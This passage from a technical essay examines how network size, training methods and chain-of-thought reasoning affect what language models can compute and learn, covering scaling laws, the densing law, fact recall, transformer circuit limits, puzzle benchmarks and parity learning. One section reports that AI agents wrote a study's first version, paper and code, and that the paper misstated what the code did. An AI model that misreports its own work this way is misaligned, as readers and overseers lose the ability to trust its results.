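| 0 | 0.31 | 1.5 billion |
| 1 | 0.16 | 11 billion |
| 2 | 0.08 | 81 billion |
| 3 | 0.04 | 590 billion |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.3 trillion |

Each halving of the error multiplies the number of parameters by 7.3. The number of parameters therefore grows exponentially with the number of halvings, but only polynomially, as a fixed power, with 1 divided by the error. Both descriptions fit the same table. Similarly, the size of a grid of stored values grows exponentially with the number of decimal places of accuracy, but polynomially with 1 divided by the error.

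The total loss also falls by less with each halving. The first lowers it by 0.16 and adds about 10 billion parameters, while the fourth lowers it by only 0.02 and adds nearly 4 trillion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise notes that multiplying computing power by a large factor may reduce loss only modestly.

Benchmark scores give a third way to count. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from thousands of open-weight models on six benchmarks. It estimates the score that only the top 2% of models exceed for each amount of computation used in initial training. With 10²⁴ calculations, that score was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

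On each benchmark, this score followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of computing power. In the middle of the curve, each additional percentage point multiplies the computing power needed by about the same factor, so the requirement grows exponentially with the score. Near the top, the gap to the highest possible score shrinks as a power law in computing power, so the requirement grows polynomially in one divided by that gap. More computing power can't raise the score above the top of the curve.

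The right measure of progress depends on what the model is for. A model that makes a mistake in one of every hundred steps will complete about a hundred steps on average before going wrong, and halving its error rate doubles that number. For someone who wants longer stretches of correct work, progress is therefore proportional to one divided by the error rate. If the error rate follows a power law in network size, the size needed grows polynomially with that progress. It may grow exponentially if progress is measured in points gained on an exam.

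If difficulty means the accuracy required, the scaling laws support Sutskever's claim. Ord, Coveney and Succi still have a good point that resources growing as the thirteenth or twentieth power of accuracy are too much in practice, whether or not we call that growth exponential. Those powers come from a formula that treats the unpredictable part of text as an error that a larger model could remove. With the Chinchilla formula, halving both the loss due to limited model size and the loss due to limited text takes about 50 times the computing power, which is a lot but far less than the factor of about a million implied by the twentieth power.

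### Skills need fewer parameters each year

Scaling laws hold the training method fixed, but methods improve, so the size needed for a given score falls. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this using capacity density. They trained six small reference models and used them to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match another model's benchmark scores. A model's capacity density is this estimate divided by its actual number of parameters. For example, a model with 2 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of three.

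They applied this to 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or about every 3.5 months by a later estimate. At the slower rate, the number of parameters needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of nearly 11 in a year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, from February 2024, matched Mistral-7B, which came out four months earlier and has almost three times as many parameters.

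The exact rate is uncertain. The largest reference model had only 0.8 billion parameters, so the estimates for models with tens of billions of parameters extrapolate far beyond that size. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate also depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. Developers may also have trained their models on material that resembles the benchmarks.

Part of the gain comes from training small models on more text. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 3.3 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even unlimited text would reduce the required size only to 2.3 billion parameters, a factor of three. More text of the same kind therefore can't explain an elevenfold reduction every year. The rest must come from other changes, such as better training data and methods,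 or from benchmark scores that rise without a matching fall in the loss.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that progress also differs between kinds of task. For a given amount of computing power, the best attainable scores on four of the six benchmarks stayed about the same from one generation of models to the next, but those on mathematics kept rising. Because this comparison holds computing power fixed instead of size, some of the improvement that Xiao and colleagues found may come from more training per parameter.

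### Facts need as many parameters as before

A model can learn one method of long division and use it on any pair of numbers, but one museum's opening date doesn't help it predict another's. If facts like these can't be compressed, a small new model should store no more of them than an old model of the same size.

In 2026, the chief scientist of an AI start-up tested this with 1,400 questions on subjects such as the founding years of universities, the mouths of rivers and the specialities of individual computer scientists. The questions were sorted into seven tiers of 200, from well known to very obscure, according to which of six increasingly able models could answer them. For example, a question belonged in the third tier if a model with 32 billion parameters answered it correctly and one with 7.6 billion didn't.

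The latest version of the study relates scores to size for 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size explained 91% of the variance.

The study measured progress over time using 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. If the densing law held for these facts, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Even at the top of the interval, the size needed for a given score would take more than a year to halve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require reasoning, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month.

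The first version of this study had serious flaws. Its author later explained that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days and that nobody else had reviewed them. Two researchers who re-ran the code found that it didn't match the paper. Models lost points for wrong answers, so they could have a negative score in a tier. The paper stated that these scores stayed negative, but the code changed them to zero, which especially helped small models because they guess more often. The two also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including many about researchers who share a name with someone else.

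These errors greatly changed the study's best-known results, its estimates of the sizes of closed models. The study first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. The reviewers corrected both errors and got about 1.5 trillion, but they didn't trust that number either. The author agreed that the method can't currently give reliable sizes for closed models. The latest version of the study no longer deducts points for wrong answers and gives a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion for GPT-5.5.

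Refusals make such estimates even less reliable, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. The method gives about 1.6 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and only 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8, which refuses far more often.

The finding about time held up much better. The reviewers repeated the analysis with adjustments for each developer and model family, without the models that had set the boundaries between tiers, and with and without the scoring error. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero in every version. The reviewers noted that this doesn't refute the densing law in general, because Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover recall of obscure facts.

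The study also found that total parameters predict a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge better than active parameters do, explaining 67% of the variance in scores compared with 41%. This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts. But the reviewers noted that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a narrow range that limits how much of the variance active parameters can explain. When they compared how well each count predicted a model's size, the difference was small.

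### How many bits a parameter can store

Other researchers have measured how much a network can memorise. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies and found that they could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or about 1.4 in a mixture of experts. John Morris and colleagues used a different method and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model that uses 8 bits for each parameter can't store more than 8 bits of information per parameter.

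The number of parameters needed is therefore roughly proportional to the number of facts. A date of birth within a 200-year period is one of about 73,000 possible dates, so specifying it takes about 16 bits, or about 8 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Storing a million people's dates of birth takes about 8 million parameters, and a billion people's takes about 8 billion.

In the study of obscure facts, by contrast, each additional 16 points took ten times the parameters. The results differ because each tier of questions in that study contains facts that only a much larger model knows, so a model has to learn many more facts to gain the same number of points.

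A model's store of facts doesn't have to be exponentially large, as a table of answers for every possible picture would, because its training text can't contain more facts than people have written down. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 equals about 2.8 bits per token, so its 1.4 trillion training tokens contain about 4 trillion bits that it couldn't predict. At 2 bits per parameter, about 2 trillion parameters could store them all, only slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Pro has.

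A model that stores facts still has a minimum size that better training can't reduce. It can be smaller if it looks facts up in a database or on the web instead, since it then needs parameters only for finding and using them.

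## Do longer problems need larger networks or more steps?

The argument from the brain covers only what people do in a fraction of a second, and many tasks take much longer. In ten minutes of work on a tax return, the brain's neurons have time for 60,000 successive steps at 10 milliseconds each. A forward network with one copy of the brain for each step would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ units. The brain instead reuses the same neurons at each step. A language model can do something similar by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. A longer problem then needs more steps, but not necessarily a larger network.

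### What one pass through a transformer can compute

In each layer of a transformer, an operation called attention lets every position in the text collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes that information. Each layer handles all positions at the same time, so the number of successive operations depends only on the number of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, for example, has 48 layers, so it performs 48 rounds of attention before producing the first token of its answer, however many steps of reasoning the question requires.

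Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on what transformers can compute. If the numbers inside a transformer have on the order of log n bits for a text of n tokens, then threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many units can do everything the transformer can do in one pass. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. It includes parity and sorting, but most theorists believe that it leaves out many problems with efficient algorithms, such as deciding whether a sentence follows the rules of a given grammar. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to numbers far more precise than any practical transformer uses.

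The limit is tighter still if the number of bits is fixed and the computer rounds after every addition, as real computers do. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under these conditions, a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can do no more than a polynomial-size circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers. Such circuits can't even compute parity once the input is long enough.

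These results describe what happens as problems get longer, so a particular transformer could still solve short versions of a hard problem. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that their proof doesn't apply to a model that reads its own earlier output.

### A series of lookups

The claim that TC⁰ leaves out problems with efficient algorithms is a conjecture. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on any conjecture. Their task is a series of lookups in which the result from one table determines which row to read in the next. For example, the first table might list each person's employer, the second each employer's city, and the third each city's mayor.

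The text lists the tables in reverse order, so the table needed last comes first. Each position can collect information only from earlier positions, so the network has to process the table of mayors without information about which city will matter. The product of three numbers limits how much information a layer can pass along: the number of attention heads (the parts that collect information in parallel), the width of each head, and the number of bits per value. The proof shows that if this product is too small, many different versions of the tables leave the final position with the same information after each layer. After the last layer, some of these versions still require different answers, so the network must get at least one wrong.

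A network with L layers cannot perform L lookups in a text of n tokens if the product is n^(1/2^(4L)) or less. Adding one layer reduces the required size to a fixed power of log n. Writing down the L intermediate results also reduces it to this level, and the transformer then needs only one layer.

Chen and colleagues call the task "exponentially harder" with one layer too few because they compare a power of n with a power of log n. The width they prove necessary is only polynomial and grows very slowly. With one layer and a million tokens, the product only has to exceed 2.4, which it does in any real transformer. The theorem is good evidence that depth matters for long chains of lookups, but it doesn't show that any existing model is too small.

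### Writing out the steps

Chain of thought is intermediate text that a language model writes and then reads before it answers. For example, a model can find the parity of 100 bits by writing down the parity so far after each bit. The 198-unit circuit for this task contains 99 copies of the same pair of units. With a chain of thought, the model can use one pair 99 times instead, although a transformer also needs some units to find the right bit in the text.

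Li and colleagues proved that this works for any circuit. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out a circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, and its width needs to grow only as log n. The construction has four parts:

1. Number the gates so that each takes its inputs only from the original bits or from gates with lower numbers.
2. For each position in the text, store the type of the next gate and the numbers of its two inputs in the position encoding, the list of values that tells the network where it is in the text.
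3. Use attention to fetch the values of those two inputs from the text.
4. Use a small network to apply AND, OR or NOT, and write the result as the next token.

Any efficient algorithm can be turned into a circuit of polynomial size, so a transformer can carry it out by writing polynomially many tokens.

The network in this proof is narrow, but its position encodings contain the circuit's entire wiring. In a circuit of a million gates, it takes 20 bits to identify a gate, so recording two inputs for every gate takes about 40 million bits. The theorem also allows a different network for each input length. The number of parameters can therefore still grow with the number of gates in the general case. A network doesn't need to store the wiring gate by gate for a task that repeats the same rule at every step, like parity.

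A very short chain adds little. If a model writes only ten bits before answering, there are 1,024 possible chains, and a circuit could check them all at once and keep the consistent one. So a number of steps proportional to log n doesn't take a transformer beyond the limits of a single pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise finds that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a number proportional to n adds real power on sequential problems. Some tasks also have a minimum number of steps. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that for repeated lookups, the chain may have to grow at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size.

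Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers on problems of different lengths. One task was to work out the result of a series of reorderings of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. With a chain of thought, even shallow networks could learn the task, and a single layer was enough for another task, repeatedly squaring a number.

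A chain of thought also gives a network more to learn from, because every intermediate result is a training target. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results but didn't let them read the results back. These networks did worse on all three tasks that theorists believe are sequential. The theory also explains an earlier finding that models do no better when they write a row of dots before the answer, because dots don't carry intermediate results forward.

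### How reliable each step has to be

A chain of thought lets a small network take many steps, but a mistake in any of them can spoil the answer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculated how many steps a model can complete. If it gets each step right with probability p, it gets H steps in a row right with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to a required success rate s gives

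H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50% on a task of H steps, the error per step must be about 0.69/H. A task of 100 steps therefore allows an error of 0.69% per step, and a task of 1,000 steps allows 0.069%. A success rate of 99% requires an error 69 times smaller.

Suppose the error per step falls as a power of network size, in proportion to N^(−a), where N is the number of parameters. Since the error has to fall as 1/H, N must grow as H^(1/a). This is polynomial in the number of steps, but how fast it grows depends heavily on a:

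| Exponent a | Increase in size for twice as many steps | Increase in size for ten times as many steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.34 | 7.7 times | about 870 times |
| 0.076 | about 9,000 times | about 1.4 × 10¹³ times |

Hoffmann and Kaplan found the last two exponents for language models. These exponents describe how fast the loss in predicting ordinary text falls, but nobody has shown that errors in a chain of reasoning fall at the same rate.

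The calculation also depends on these assumptions:

- The error is the same at every step, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely.
- The model never notices and corrects a mistake.
- The error keeps falling towards zero as the network grows. If it levelled off at 0.1%, no network of any size could complete more than about 690 steps half the time.

### Measurements of long runs

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The models were Qwen3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Gemma3, with 4 to 27 billion. They had to answer without a chain of thought.

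All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would give that result. At a constant 1%, the chance would take 69 turns to fall to 50%. Larger models stayed correct for more turns, and the gains didn't seem to shrink with size. Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes per family, so the exponent a is still unknown for this task.

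The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a record that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the worse the model did on turn 100. With a completely correct record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect on that turn. But they too got worse when the record contained mistakes, so a larger network didn't solve this problem. Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought stayed just as accurate on turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

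Models could also add many more numbers in a single turn when they wrote out the steps. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, couldn't get past six numbers, and DeepSeek-V3 failed at four. DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to write long chains of thought, managed more than 100. Among other models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

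The limits on fixed-depth transformers don't explain the failures at four or six numbers. Adding up a list is in TC⁰, so a transformer could in principle do it in one pass, but these models evidently hadn't learned to. The experiment therefore shows how much a chain of thought helped existing models, but not that they needed one.

Taking a majority vote among several attempts helped Gemma3 12B only slightly. A likely reason is that attempts by the same model share many of their errors, as neighbouring neurons do. If the attempts were independent, voting could in theory make each step reliable with little extra computation, as in von Neumann's scheme for unreliable circuits.

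The length of tasks that models can complete has grown much faster than a fixed power law in network size would allow. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4. In May 2026, METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the most its tasks can measure reliably and more than 270 times the figure for GPT-4. If the number of steps grew in proportion to human time, and the required network size grew as the cube of the number of steps, the newer model would have to be about 20 million times the size of GPT-4. No computer could run a network that large, so most of the improvement must have come from better training, longer chains of thought and the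 correction of mistakes.

### Logic grids

These addition tasks follow a fixed procedure, but a logic puzzle also requires a search. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 puzzles about a row of houses. Each house has one occupant with a name, a favourite drink, a hobby and so on, and the model must work out who lives where from clues such as "the person who likes milk is Eric". With N houses and M attributes, there are (N!)ᴹ possible arrangements. Three houses with three attributes have 216, and six houses with six attributes have about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

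The general problem is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and that a proposed solution is easy to check. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each model solved completely, grouped by the number of possible arrangements:

| Model | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 10 billion | Over 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
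| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 67.8% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| OpenAI's o1, size unpublished | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |

Making Llama 50 times larger doubled its score on the smallest puzzles but hardly helped on the larger ones. DeepSeek-R1 is less than twice the size of the largest Llama, but it solved nearly three quarters of the puzzles in the third group. The main difference is that R1, like OpenAI's o1, had learned to write long chains of thought. An early version of o1, o1-preview, wrote about 5,300 hidden tokens per puzzle on average, while GPT-4o, which didn't have this training, wrote about 540.

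One long attempt solved more of the largest puzzles than many short ones. GPT-4o made 128 attempts at each puzzle, using about 70,000 tokens per puzzle, and at least one attempt was correct for 7% of the largest puzzles. With less than a tenth as many tokens, o1-preview solved 17%. Someone would also have to pick out the correct attempts for GPT-4o to reach 7%. When its answer was chosen by majority vote, GPT-4o solved none of the largest puzzles.

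A model that writes a few thousand tokens can't check billions of arrangements one by one, so it must use the clues to rule out large groups of them at once. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues therefore also measured difficulty by running a standard program for logic problems and counting its conflicts, the times it reached a contradiction and had to go back. For puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview wrote about 400 hidden tokens per conflict. Above about 30 conflicts, its hidden reasoning stopped getting longer, and it often failed.

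So the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the amount of searching, until the model reached some limit. If the amount of searching grows exponentially with the size of the grid, as most theorists expect in the worst case, the chain of thought has to grow exponentially too. A larger network could reduce the number of steps, but if the usual conjectures are right, it would need more than polynomially many units to solve the hardest grids without any steps.

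### Long answers and long searches

A puzzle can also take exponentially many steps because its answer is that long. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks of different sizes from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each additional disk roughly doubles its length. But choosing the next move is easy. The disk to move on move t depends only on how many times 2 divides t, so the smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered move. A small network with a 64-bit counter could find each move for 64 disks, although it would have to write out about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves to give the full solution.

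| Puzzle | Length of the answer | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n disks | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | A simple rule gives each move |
| Logic grid, N houses and M attributes | N × M entries | NP-complete |
| Blocks World, n blocks, any valid plan | Proportional to n | Proportional to n |
| Blocks World, n blocks, shortest plan | Proportional to n | NP-hard |

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of n checkers, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. The researchers used 25 samples at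 each level of difficulty and let Claude and DeepSeek write up to 64,000 tokens.

Accuracy on every puzzle fell to nearly zero beyond some level of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but almost always failed with eight, which takes 255. Near the point of failure, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct algorithm hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limit in reasoning.

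Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were at fault. This comment, much of which Lawsen credits to the AI model Claude Opus, makes three main points:

- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so models got zero for puzzles that nobody can solve.
- Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, so the answer for 13 disks doesn't fit into 64,000. Some models also cut their answers short, and one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".
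- When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models got it right nearly every time, in fewer than 5,000 tokens.

The first point is correct, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The token limit doesn't explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks either, because 255 moves take only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the failures came well before the limit and suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write. The third point shows that an exponentially long answer can have a very short description. It is weaker evidence of reasoning, because many textbooks contain programs for the Tower of Hanoi, and Lawsen ran too few trials to support firm statistical conclusions.

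Small errors at each move could produce much of the apparent collapse. With an error rate of 0.27% per move, a model would succeed 92% of the time with five disks, 50% with eight and 6% with ten. A graph of success against the number of disks shows a sudden failure, although the model is equally reliable at every move. To handle one more disk with the same success rate, the model would have to halve its error rate. If it did so only by growing, its size would increase exponentially with the number of disks, but only polynomially with the number of moves. A model that writes a program to generate the moves doesn't need to grow in this way.

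A constant error rate can't explain everything in the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. It also made far more correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi than in River Crossing, which Shojaee and colleagues attribute partly to how often each puzzle appears in training text.

Both puzzle studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025 that developers have since replaced. The failures show the limits of what those networks had learned to do, but they don't establish a minimum network size for solving the puzzles.

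### Tiny networks that run many times

A network can also reuse its layers without writing any text. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only two layers and 7 million parameters. It solves puzzles from ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

The model keeps two lists of numbers, z_L and z_H, and updates them with the same small network, f. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) writes the updates as

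z_L ← f(z_L, z_H + x)

z_H ← f(z_H, z_L)

where x represents the puzzle. The model applies the first update several times, then the second once, and repeats the whole cycle. With three cycles of six inner updates each, for example, it would use f 21 times, so the information would pass through 42 layers while the number of parameters stayed the same.

An earlier design, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, used two networks with 27 million parameters in total and solved 40.3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The Tiny Recursive Model, with about a quarter as many parameters, solved 44.6% of them and 8% of the puzzles in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that it scored higher than most language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters.

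The comparison is not quite fair, because the language models can also write essays and computer programs, while the tiny networks learn only to solve puzzles. Larger models have also scored much higher since then. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, gives verified ARC-AGI-1 scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Still, the tiny model's result shows that a network with about a ninth as many parameters as AlexNet is enough to solve 45% of these puzzles. It doesn't show how large a network of this design would have to be to reach 98%, or whether more cycles would be enough.

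## Can training find a small network when one exists?

A network with 32 ReLUs in one hidden layer can compute the parity of 31 bits, but Sutskever reported in his essay that he had never managed to train a network to do it. He had succeeded with 25 bits and with 29. He added that he was not claiming that longer parities are impossible to learn.

He gave no network sizes or training times, so this is only an anecdote. But we would expect a sudden limit near 30 bits if the training time doubles with each bit. There are 34 million possible inputs of 25 bits, 537 million of 29 bits and 2.1 billion of 31 bits.

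### Why parity gives gradient descent almost no signal

Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, which lists how fast the error would change as each weight changes, then shifts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

Parity can't be predicted better than chance from only part of the input. If we know 30 of 31 random bits, the last bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the total is equally likely to be odd or even. Sutskever pointed out that networks are mostly linear when training starts, and that no linear function of the bits is correlated with parity. A small change in a weight therefore helps on about as many inputs as it harms.

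Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how weakly the gradient depends on the target function. Their target was the parity of a randomly chosen subset of d bits, so there were 2ᵈ possible targets. They proved that the variance of the gradient across these targets is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights.

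The proof uses the fact that any two of these parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. A fixed function's squared correlations with uncorrelated targets can add up to no more than a fixed total, so their average over 2ᵈ targets is tiny. For 30 bits, the gradient typically changes by no more than about G/33,000 from one target to another. The random error of a batch of m examples shrinks only as 1/√m, so it takes a batch of about a billion examples to make the error as small as that change. The bound holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not remove the problem.

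Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with 10d hidden ReLUs, several times as many as the task requires. At around 30 bits, which is close to Sutskever's limit, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

This theorem does not prove that gradient descent must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Gaussian elimination learns parity easily by treating each example as an equation and solving for the subset of bits that matter. For 784 bits, it needs slightly more than 784 examples and roughly 784³, or 480 million, simple operations. The examples therefore contain enough information, and the difficulty comes from gradient descent.

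The 2017 theorem also concerns an unknown subset of the bits, while standard parity always uses all of them. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved a result for any fixed parity and networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Such a network can compute the parity with only one more hidden unit than there are relevant bits. Training started from ordinary random weights and added a little random noise at each step. The trained network's correlation with the answer is almost certainly exponentially small unless the number of steps or some other quantity, such as the width, is exponential in the number of relevant bits.

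The constants in this theorem are too loose to explain a limit at 31 bits. For a run of 100,000 steps, the theorem can guarantee failure only for parities of more than 200 bits. It also doesn't cover every network design. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that an LSTM, which reads its input one item at a time and reuses the same weights, can learn the parity of all the bits.

### Training can be hard for any algorithm

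Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training can be NP-hard even for a network of three threshold units, with two hidden units feeding one output unit. The task is to decide whether any weights fit a given set of examples. Each hidden unit divides the possible inputs with a flat boundary. Finding two suitable boundaries is at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of splitting a collection of objects into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely in one group.

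The network in this proof stays the same size while the numbers of inputs and examples grow. If P and NP are different, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the weights for every set of examples, though many sets may be easy.

A larger network can make the same examples easier to fit. Livni and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. The earlier weights can then usually stay at their random starting values, because solving linear equations for the output weights is enough to fit every example. For the 60,000 training digits in MNIST, this would take 60,000 units, and such a network would overfit.

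Allowing a different architecture does not always help. Livni and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain assumptions from cryptography and complexity theory, some small networks with one hidden layer produce data that no efficient algorithm can learn to predict well, even one that trains a much larger network. These proofs allow the inputs and weights to be chosen to make learning hard, so they don't imply that photographs or speech are hard to learn. As Sutskever wrote, stochastic gradient descent "just solves it in practice".

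### When only a few bits matter

In sparse parity, the answer depends on only k of the n bits. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, compare this to a light bulb with n switches, of which only k are connected. Flipping a connected switch always turns the light on or off, and the learner has to find out which switches are connected.

With 50 switches and three connections, there are 19,600 possible subsets. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so twenty examples are usually enough to find the right one. But with n switches and k connections, checking every subset takes about nᵏ steps, and theorists believe that no algorithm can do much better if some of the examples are wrong.

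Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that ordinary training can solve small versions of this task. They tested fifteen network designs on inputs of n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 mattered. Every combination succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its trials, given a suitable learning rate (the size of each adjustment). The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, though the exponent increased for larger n.

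The error usually stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the weights were changing steadily while the error stayed flat. Training did not appear to be searching at random, because a random search sometimes succeeds early and none of a million trials did.

They explain this with a unit whose weights all start at 1. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, the unit switches on when most of its inputs are positive, so it takes a majority vote. A majority vote correlates weakly with parities of a few bits, and more weakly with parities of more bits. As a result, the gradient is slightly larger for the weights on relevant bits. For 100 bits of which four matter, the difference is on the order of 1/1,000, so detecting it takes on the order of a million examples. Repeated training steps then amplify the difference.

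If training takes nᵏ computation, the amount grows polynomially with n for a fixed k. But it grows exponentially with k, so if half of all the bits matter, it grows exponentially with n.

### Width as a parallel search

Edelman and colleagues showed that a learner can pay this cost in several ways. Training can succeed for every choice of the k bits only if, apart from logarithmic factors,

r × T × m / δ > C(n, k) / 2

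- r is the number of parameters.
- T is the number of training steps.
- m is the number of examples.
- δ is the chance of success.
- C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n.

There are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose ten relevant bits out of 784. The product of a million parameters, a million steps and a million examples is only 10¹⁸, so the chance that training succeeds on the hardest choice of bits is at most about one in 10,000, even though eleven hidden ReLUs are enough to compute the answer. The proof assumes that small errors in the gradient are always as unhelpful as possible, so the limit on real training may be less severe.

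Edelman and colleagues also proved that gradient descent can succeed with different mixtures of width and data. In their design, each hidden unit starts with only some of its weights above zero. For a fixed k, the requirements at the two extremes grow as follows:

| Non-zero starting weights per unit | Width | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of the n inputs | Independent of n | nᵏ⁺¹ log n |
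| A fixed number | nᵏ | n² log n |

A unit that starts with only a few non-zero weights rarely has them on all the relevant bits. When it does, training needs far fewer examples to distinguish those bits from the rest. A wide network is more likely to contain such a unit, so adding width amounts to searching many sets of starting weights in parallel.

An experiment with about 200,000 training runs tested the trade-off between network width and training data. The inputs had 50 to 300 bits, of which only three or four affected the correct answer. The networks had 10 to 100,000 hidden units, and the training sets had 100 to a million examples. Increasing the width never made success noticeably less likely, and for some training sets it raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Training took many more steps when there were barely enough examples.

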